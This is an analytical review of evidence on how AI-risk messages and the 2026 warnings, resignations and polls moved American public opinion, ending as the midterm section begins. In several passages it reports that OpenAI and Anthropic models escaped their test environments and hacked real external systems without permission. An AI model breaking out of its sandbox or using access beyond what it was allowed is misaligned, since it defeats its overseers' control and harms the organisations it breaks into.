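Only the figures in bold remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results even if all 69 were false.

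The first step of the psychological argument holds, since the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The third step mostly fails. If anything, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in experiment 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop was probably due to chance, because it did not reappear in experiment 3, which had more participants, but a reader who already believed in distraction could reasonably want another test.

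People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising because an existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps many people did not take the question literally.

These experiments provide little evidence about the version of the argument that concerns institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to research funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts to consult. Attention is much scarcer in institutions, because a legislative committee that spends its spring on extinction cannot use that time for other subjects. To test whether institutions are distracted, researchers would need editors or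 legislators as participants, or records of how they spent their time.

### What a shift on a scale means for 100 readers

In the first experiment, reading the existential headlines raised ratings by an average of 0.28 on a five-point scale. The ratings of 100 readers would therefore total 28 points more than those of 100 similar people who read nothing. If every reader whose answer changed moved up exactly one step, 28 readers would have changed their answer and 72 would not.

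Other combinations of changes among 100 readers would give the same average. Seven readers could have jumped from 1 to 5, or 38 could have moved up a step while ten found the headlines so far-fetched that they moved down one. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show which of these happened, because nobody gave a rating both with and without the headlines. Their drop of 0.42 is also proportionally smaller than the rise of 0.28. The drop covers about 5 percent of the nine steps on a ten-point scale, while the rise covers 7 percent of the four steps on a five-point scale.

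Asking people the same question twice shows who changed their answer. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, did this in an informal 2024 survey, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* About 500 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of several short arguments and estimated it again. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

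Many of those 35 changes were probably noise. Some participants had answered with a slider, and it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. AI Impacts had also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments. Without the dummy, readers might have credited every increase to the arguments.

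### Wording matters less than content

Many critics also object when journalists and companies say that an AI model "thinks" or "decides". They fear that making the model sound like a person leads readers to overestimate what AI can do or to blame the software for what its makers did. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

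Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or about the systems that recommend videos and products. Each text came in two versions. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them." Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm, and said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, how far safety testing could prevent harm, and whether AI was good for society.

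The human-sounding language made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

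A fifth group, of 97 people, read a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about the loss of human control changed. Although the packet made them more pessimistic about AI, it seems to have had little effect on how they ranked developers' responsibility for harm. The data fit no change about three times better than they fit a change. This may be the study's most important result for accountability.

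The doomsday results are weaker evidence than the comparison of wordings. The researchers compared each doomsday reader's answers before and after reading, but did not compare these readers with anyone else. The questions on responsibility, control and testing also changed between the two surveys, so confidence in testing could have fallen simply because the second set of questions prompted more doubt. The shift in views on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

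People can notice the slant of an article without adopting it. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) randomly gave 1,151 Germans, most of them employed, one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that share a workspace with factory staff. Each article was either positive or negative and dealt with safety, job security or workers' autonomy. In one pair, the robots would cut serious injuries by 30 percent in the positive article and raise them by 30 percent in the negative one.

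Readers found the negative articles far more frightening, but their opinions of such robots differed only a little. On a 100-point scale, perceived benefits averaged 64.8 after a positive article and 62.8 after a negative one, and the robots' overall value averaged 60.0 and 56.8. Perceived risk differed by 5.6 points. According to the paper's text, the negative articles raised perceived risk, but the printed averages show the opposite, perhaps because the scale scored safety. Among readers of the negative articles, those who saw high risks gave less credit to the benefits, a pattern that did not appear among readers of the positive articles.

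This was one short article about factory robots, which many people have never worked with, so their opinions should have been fairly easy to influence. Opinions about chatbots, which people use themselves, could be harder to shift. But a factory robot doesn't threaten office workers, and a more personal danger might have had a larger effect.

### A lecture at Harvard

Longer and more demanding arguments may do more than headlines. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, responded to questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. Respondents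 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody stopped AI companies.

Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

The median and the average differ so much because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent or 60–80 percent, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median is the middle answer, here the 45th of 89. When that answer falls in the next range, the median jumps by 20 points, even if only a few people near the middle have moved, so the average is the better summary.

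Newcomers moved most:

| Said they had known about the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern is plausible, because someone who has heard the arguments before has less to learn from them. But the groups are so tiny that twenty percent of the experts is two people. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour with a specialist could easily change how much people think they knew before.

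The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title says that everyone will die. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seventy percent of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's starting estimate of 50 percent was also ten times the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that survey did not tell people to assume that nobody would stop the companies. The talk might have less effect on a less interested audience, or it might have more, since the people who knew least changed their views most.

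There was no control group either, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the arguments. AI Impacts found that some people give different answers when asked the same question twice. Others may have felt they were expected to give a higher number after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate the lecture's effect. Soares was also assessing his own lecture. It would have been better to invite twice as many people and randomly assign half of them to a lecture on something else.

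### Catastrophic messages or concrete ones

Some campaigners who fear existential risk have concluded that they should mostly talk about other topics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for organizations that want stronger AI policy, and they accept that AI could cause human extinction. They want to raise the salience of AI because they think politicians will otherwise follow the technology industry.

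They give three psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. They also engage best with information about their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Stories about lost jobs or a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot do not have these problems. People can imagine these things happening to their own family, and vivid examples make a danger seem more common.

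In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk came last.

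This method is good at ranking messages because people cannot call everything compelling. But a message that ranks last can still persuade people. The survey did not ask for people's views before and after they saw the messages, include a group that saw no messages, or check whether people then did anything. Trippenbach and colleagues set out to find the messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured which messages people found compelling.

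The ranking also fits their theory less well than they suggest. Weapons of mass destruction are catastrophic and outside most people's personal experience, yet messages about them ranked above those on inequality and mental health, which many people do experience. People may find a known type of catastrophe easier to believe in than an unknown one. If so, the problem with existential risk would be that people find it implausible, rather than too big or too frightening.

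Other experiments support part of the case. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, which fits the ranking. But they took existential risk more seriously after reading just five headlines about it, which should not have happened if people reliably dismissed reminders of death. The Harvard audience did not recoil from the subject either, although people who do would not have attended.

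Concrete warnings do not reliably lead to demands for action. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly selected some of 2,440 American adults to be told that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. Jobs are the most compelling theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, but the earlier dates made people only slightly more anxious about their own jobs and did not meaningfully change support for retraining or a universal basic income.

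Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A very compelling message can therefore still fail to produce political pressure. Messages about children may do better, since parents often expect the government to protect children from dangerous products.

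Campaigners may be able to make warnings about future AI catastrophes more credible by describing real incidents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The first script justified fear of a catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings about future catastrophes no longer struck them as scaremongering.

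This fits the idea that people discount existential risk mainly because it seems implausible. However, Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and the second script differed in other ways, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Different people in a different month might also have reacted differently to the old script. The groups did agree on policy. Already in the first round, people supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a campaign for safety rules may not need to settle the argument about extinction first.

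A distant danger can also be made personal. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a team at the University of Michigan had people write a story with an AI model about their own life in a future that resulted from a policy choice. One experiment with 1,007 people dealt with science funding, and another with 894 people dealt with cyberattacks on satellites. Neither topic is AI risk, but both are remote from most people's lives. Compared with reading an expert's account of the same future, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers normally differ.)

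The experiments shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect for science funding was small enough to be chance. If closeness drove political views, the two effects should have been similar. People can clearly be made to feel that a danger is personal, but what they then want the government to do seems to depend on the topic.

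So the advice to talk about jobs and children is based on good evidence about what interests people, but much weaker evidence about what makes them act. Experimenters could get better evidence about action by measuring behavior. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), for example, asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and also recorded whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes little effort, but more than ticking a box that says "strongly support".

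### Who delivers the message, and how long it lasts

Campaigners often point out that leading experts fear extinction, but in AI Impacts' survey this was the least effective argument at raising people's estimates of the risk. Participants read that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. One reader of the results offered the convincing explanation that 5 percent may have sounded reassuring, because participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11. A statement without a number, such as the Center for AI Safety's, would avoid this problem.

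Messages about expert agreement have worked better on other questions. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research. They worked indirectly, by persuading readers that more scientists agreed, which made the readers more hopeful and improved their opinion of AI. This result concerns AI's benefits and may not carry over to its dangers. A campaigner can truthfully say that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but only that many AI experts take the risk of extinction seriously, and an opponent can reply by quoting an expert who doesn't.

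The source of a message may matter as much as its content. In the dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) describes an experiment that tests the effect of the source separately. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Zhang measured people's trust in AI and in science before and after. The release contains the raw data but no findings, and even a clear result would need to be replicated in the United States before being applied there.

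Evidence on elite cues comes mostly from surveys. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and of the US Democrats favored moderating AI output more than supporters of other parties did. The researchers point out that this matches what leaders of those parties say. The Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 and opposite ones two years later, after a change of president. Elite cues would produce both patterns, but people also choose parties that share their values. A simple experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could show a random half of Republicans a statement from President Trump that plays down AI risk, then compare their answers with those of the other half.

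It is also unclear how long any of these effects last. Hou and colleagues and Kestin and Soares measured opinions right after people had read or listened, so the shifts could have faded within a day. Climate research offers some reassurance. In *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers gave a random group of Americans a message about scientific agreement, and the effect remained when they surveyed more than 4,000 people again 26 days later. But the case for existential risk from AI takes several steps to explain, so it may be harder to remember than a statement that nearly all scientists agree.

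Most experiments on AI risk messages have given readers only one side of the argument, whereas people usually hear both in public debate. In the first round of its experiment, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. Of the 40 participants, 21 then lowered their estimate of the danger, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on the whole. The first round was too small for its exact numbers to mean much.

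## The warnings and incidents of 2026 and how opinion moved

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Americans heard about the dangers of AI for weeks from AI companies, a researcher who had quit one of them, and a president who called the danger a hoax. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, usually read one message once. Polls from these months are weak evidence about what caused opinions to change, because people were not randomly assigned to hear different messages, but they do show how people across the country answered while the argument was going on.

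### From the summer disclosures to the White House

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company, and Reuters reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) that neither company knew at first. Because the developers announced the incidents themselves, the public's understanding of what happened depended heavily on what the developers chose to describe.

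The Associated Press described the incidents in two ways. On September 10, it wrote that the models had "broken out of testing environments". On September 27, in an analysis published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), it wrote that agents had hacked external websites "after being allowed to escape". The first wording will probably lead readers to blame the models, because only the second implies that a company let them out.

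On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but figures like that usually count the screens on which a post appeared. Far fewer people will have read the whole argument, and many of those readers don't live in the United States.

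Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

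Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI models act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

That month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also described the most advanced American models as dangerous in essays, posts and speeches, and asked for regulation and independent testing before release. Altman attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI on September 23. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. They also said that independent auditors should check the companies if the government would not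 regulate them.

President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. On September 29, he met technology leaders at the White House, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), he said afterwards that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Within weeks he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. His supporters therefore heard first that the danger was invented, and then that the companies had promised to police themselves.

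### Priority rose more than worry

The clearest change in the polls was in how many people saw AI as a priority. Navigator Research asks people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. Seven percent picked AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. No other issue in the poll grew as much during the year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent). If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, which is typical, chance would rarely move these figures by more than about 3 points, so the rise is almost certainly real.

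Questions about concern and regulation moved much less. The table includes only pairs of results in which one pollster repeated a question.

| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the top five issues (Navigator Research) | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, October 2026 |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
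| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults over the four days ending September 20. The 39 percent was the highest figure since they began asking the question in March, hence the "new high" in the headline. But the poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about as large, a 3-point difference could easily be chance.

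This fits McCombs and Shaw's account of agenda setting, and the coverage reached people. In the same Reuters poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience.

A more mundane explanation is that concern had less room to rise than AI's priority as an issue. Before the summer, more than half of Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, while nearly nine in ten did not rank it among their top five issues.

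RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 percent of respondents to a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September, after all the warnings. The differences between these pollsters' results more likely come from their samples and wording than from opinion becoming more alarmed in the spring and the warnings then reassuring people.

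YouGov's series on fear of extinction compares September 2026 with 2023, so it cannot show how much of the rise among liberals came after Coxon resigned. The public was already pessimistic before the September warnings. In March 2026, 47 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI's effects on society would be mostly or entirely negative, and only 16 percent expected mostly or entirely positive effects.

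### What else could explain the rise

A before-and-after comparison can show that answers changed and roughly when. To credit the change to an event, we also need to know what people would have answered without it. We can make a crude guess by extending the earlier trend. The share of people who put AI in their top five rose by 4 points in the eight months to August, or half a point a month. At that pace it would have reached 12 percent in October, but the actual figure was 9 points higher.

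Those 9 points include the effect of everything unusual that happened between the two readings, and two readings are weak evidence of a trend. The August poll may also reflect some of the reaction to the summer disclosures. Navigator's September interviews may have taken place before or after Coxon's posts, so only the October figure certainly follows his resignation. By then the public had also heard from Altman, Amodei and the United Nations human rights chief, and a monthly poll cannot separate their effects.

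Several other developments could have pushed AI up the list.

- **An earlier trend.** The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in May 2026, before the companies disclosed anything. It had been 40 percent in 2023.
- **Job fears.** In McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in June 2026. Among people aged 65 and over it rose only from 58 to 63 percent.
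- **Data centers.** In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers in the country. In a poll from early 2026 that RealClearPolling describes, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of the 21 percent who named job loss.
- **The election campaign.** Americans were due to vote for Congress on November 3. A campaign cannot lift every issue in a poll that allows only five choices, but it could have lifted AI if candidates talked about it more than before.

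Navigator's answer option was just "AI," so a person worried about an electricity bill and a person worried about extinction would both have chosen it. The poll separately asked which two aspects of AI concerned people most. Safety and security came first with 44 percent, but that option combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity.

The best sign that the warnings were not the only cause of the shift in opinion is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted October 12–18. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people were worried that AI was moving too fast, which fits the September warnings. But the share who expected AI to harm the environment and schools also rose sharply, and young adults drove that rise. Coxon's complaint was about superintelligence and would have given people little reason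 to worry about schools.

The warnings fit the timing of the shift better than worries about jobs and data centers do. Those worries had built up over many months, so they do not easily explain why the share of people who made AI a priority rose by 10 points in two months. The campaign is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it intensified in the same weeks and because candidates may have talked about AI partly in response to the warnings.

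Better evidence would come from a survey that happened to be under way on September 8. If the pollster contacted people in random order, those who answered on September 6 and 7 would resemble those who answered on September 9 and 10, except that the second group could have seen the posts. The campaign, electricity prices and the job market would have changed very little in four days. This comparison would be close to an experiment, though it would measure only the immediate reaction.

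Data from other countries can partly test whether the congressional campaign was the main cause. Britain had no such campaign, and YouGov reported growing worry about AI there in September, in the same week as a series of warnings. If British worry was flat until that month and then jumped, that would be strong evidence against the campaign as the main cause. A steady rise since 2023 would be much less informative.

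### Did Republicans believe the president?

Trump's dismissal does not seem to have made Republicans less worried. Conservatives' fear of extinction had barely changed since 2023, and in October 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator Research they wanted more regulation of AI.

The party gap was nevertheless wide by the autumn. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Some of the gap predates the September argument. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a June Pew survey in which 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

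Democrats appear to have grown more worried about AI over the period while Republicans' views barely changed, though only one poll question covers both ends of it. In August 2025, 49 percent of each party told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was bad for humanity. In December 2026, 60 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said so, and the Republican change could be chance. The president may have worried his opponents more by denying the danger, since people can adopt the opposite view from a leader they dislike.

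### After the election

It is too early to tell whether interest in AI risk is fading, as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. Roser compares five high-quality surveys of American attitudes, all conducted between March and October. The first substantial poll after the election was by Reuters/Ipsos, which surveyed 4,136 adults on December 2–7, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

According to 凤凰网's *民调显示46%美国人对黄仁勋持负面看法，逾半数认为AI有害* (2026), a Chinese news report on the poll, 52 percent agreed that AI was bad for humanity and 31 percent disagreed. The pollsters compared the 52 percent with 47 percent in August 2025. This 5-point rise over 16 months could have happened in very different ways. The share who agreed could have reached 52 percent before the summer and stayed there, or peaked at a higher figure in October and begun to fall.

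In September, 11 percent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a positive impact on society, and 13 percent said so in December. The change shows no sign of a further loss of enthusiasm and little sign of a recovery.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because new events kept happening. In November, failures disrupted American transport and banking systems, and many cybersecurity specialists blamed organizations' attempts to patch software flaws that AI had helped to find. Fifty-eight percent of the December respondents thought AI had probably played a part in recent failures of email and flights. Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the same poll, adds that Nvidia's Huang was by then at the center of a scandal over espionage and chip smuggling. If concern stayed high in December, people may have been reacting to something recent, such as a cancelled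 flight, rather than to anything they remembered from September, so steady poll results would not show that the earlier worry had lasted.

### Why people might believe an insider

Coxon had two advantages over an outside critic. He had worked where the models are made, and he gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry altogether. That sacrifice made his warning more convincing, because he would have been unlikely to make it if he did not believe what he was saying.

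As a rough illustration, suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI developers are taking a serious risk with human lives. If a resignation like Coxon's is three times as likely when the risk is serious as when it isn't, it should raise the reader's odds to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43 percent. But AI developers employ thousands of people. If at least one of them would quit in alarm whether or not the danger was real, such a resignation is about equally likely either way, and the reader should hardly change their mind.

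His access as a pretraining researcher let him see how fast models were improving, but it did not make him an authority on whether they would kill anyone. The claims that drew so much attention were about how the companies behave and what superhuman systems will do, and another employee with the same access could disagree. Employees who doubt the danger have less reason to resign and post about it, so the public hears from an unrepresentative group. But worried employees may also stay silent, because they need the salary or expect to profit from a share sale.

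Hubinger's reply was useful because he had not quit and was still responsible for the work he was describing, so skeptics could not dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. His remark that AI could kill everyone probably did him little harm at a company that has always presented itself as the cautious one. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was more awkward for his employer and deserves more weight. His figure of 10 percent was a personal estimate, not a measurement.

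Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations on grounds of conscience among the events that send a strong signal. The resignations of February 2026 suggest that they are not enough by themselves to move public opinion much. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), published on February 16, reported that researchers who had worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly left within the previous week. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose by only 4 points between December and August, a period that includes these departures and possibly the summer disclosures.

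September differed from February in many ways. Coxon made one simple accusation against two named companies, and a senior colleague confirmed much of it within a day. The heads of the companies then gave their own warnings. The public had also just learned that models had broken into real systems, so listeners no longer had to take the danger entirely on trust. In Engagious's focus groups, the OpenAI incident moved conservatives more than warnings from company heads did, which suggests that knowing about the break-ins was the important difference. If so, Coxon's resignation was effective partly because of what the companies had disclosed before it. But with only two episodes to compare, the size of his audience or the approaching election could explain the change in public response just as well.

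### Why did the companies sound the alarm?

A company head who warns about his own product makes a less obvious sacrifice than an employee who quits. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. When a company warns that its model is dangerously powerful, it also tells investors that the model is powerful, and sounding responsible may make the company look like a safer investment.

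Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that warnings about existential risk distract from dangers that exist today, such as the military systems in which AI already helps to kill people. She thinks companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centers, hacking incidents or mass surveillance. Bender and Gebru have made the same kind of objection.

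David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He objects to slowing the technology down, whereas Shoker wants more attention paid to the harm AI is doing, so they agree only that the warnings mislead people. Sacks and Trump have their own interests in the debate, because AI has driven much of the recent growth in the American economy and the president has made deals with technology companies.

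In response, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Coxon, who no longer had a product to sell, also denied that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt".

Amodei had already responded to a related complaint, that executives like him had turned the public against AI. In an August 15 post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted at length, he agreed that the public viewed AI negatively but did not think warnings were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He argued that people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI is only the latest target. He thought an advertising campaign would not help, and that the fairest criticism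 of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Old distrust explains why the public started out suspicious, but it does not easily explain why concern grew, because decades-old distrust should have had much the same effect in 2021 as in 2026. Roser notes that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Something new must have raised concern in those five years, and it could have been warnings, chatbots, job fears or all three. Amodei wrote before September, so his argument cannot show how that month's warnings affected opinion.

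*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that as the share sale approached, Amodei began to describe AI as multiplying what workers produce, though he had once predicted that it could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. Altman softened his message in a similar way. This helps the critics' case, because it is odd that two men who simply wanted to be frank about danger would grow more optimistic about jobs shortly before they grew more alarmed about humanity. But they may have changed their minds about jobs because the losses they expected had not happened.

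### What would separate these accounts

The motives behind such warnings are hard to test because a company like Anthropic can fear its own models and still benefit from saying so. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where honesty and self-interest would lead a company to do different things.

The rules a company asks for are one such case. Amodei says Anthropic has supported policies that slow down the largest AI companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He also favors a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Critics would expect rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, or a regulator that the companies dominate. A detailed proposal would help show who is right, especially if it let outsiders block a profitable release, and so would comparing a company's speeches with its private lobbying. If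 a developer told the United Nations that it wanted independent testing while its lobbyists removed independent testing from a bill, that would show the critics were right.

Internal records would be even better evidence of whether the public warnings are sincere. If managers wrote to each other privately about extinction, the warnings probably are sincere. If they discussed the warnings mainly as a way to impress investors or avoid questions about data centers, the critics have a strong case. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a court or a legislature demands them. Share-sale documents are easier to get, and a company can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. If executives describe a risk vividly in speeches but barely mention it in those documents, the warnings would look like publicity.

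The dates of the warnings are less useful evidence. Altman and Amodei both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, long before the share sales of 2026, which counts against the idea that they invented the danger to help sell shares. But AI developers have always needed to raise money, so almost any warning will have come shortly before a new round of fundraising.

Whatever the companies intended, a month of warnings about humanity had not made people forget AI's other dangers. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, while only 33 percent saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. Shoker's objection could still be right about Congress or the press, which researchers could check by counting articles and hearings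 on military AI, surveillance and data centers before and after September 8.

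## The 2026 US elections as a test of public pressure

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, choosing many of the politicians who can write rules for AI developers. An election can hold developers to account only if candidates take different positions on AI, enough voters know the difference and vote on it, and the winners then make rules that match their positions.

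Politicians can also change position before anyone votes. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had welcomed data centers when he was the state's lieutenant governor. As public opinion turned against them, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), but he still lost his seat.

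### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Two networks dominated, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans.

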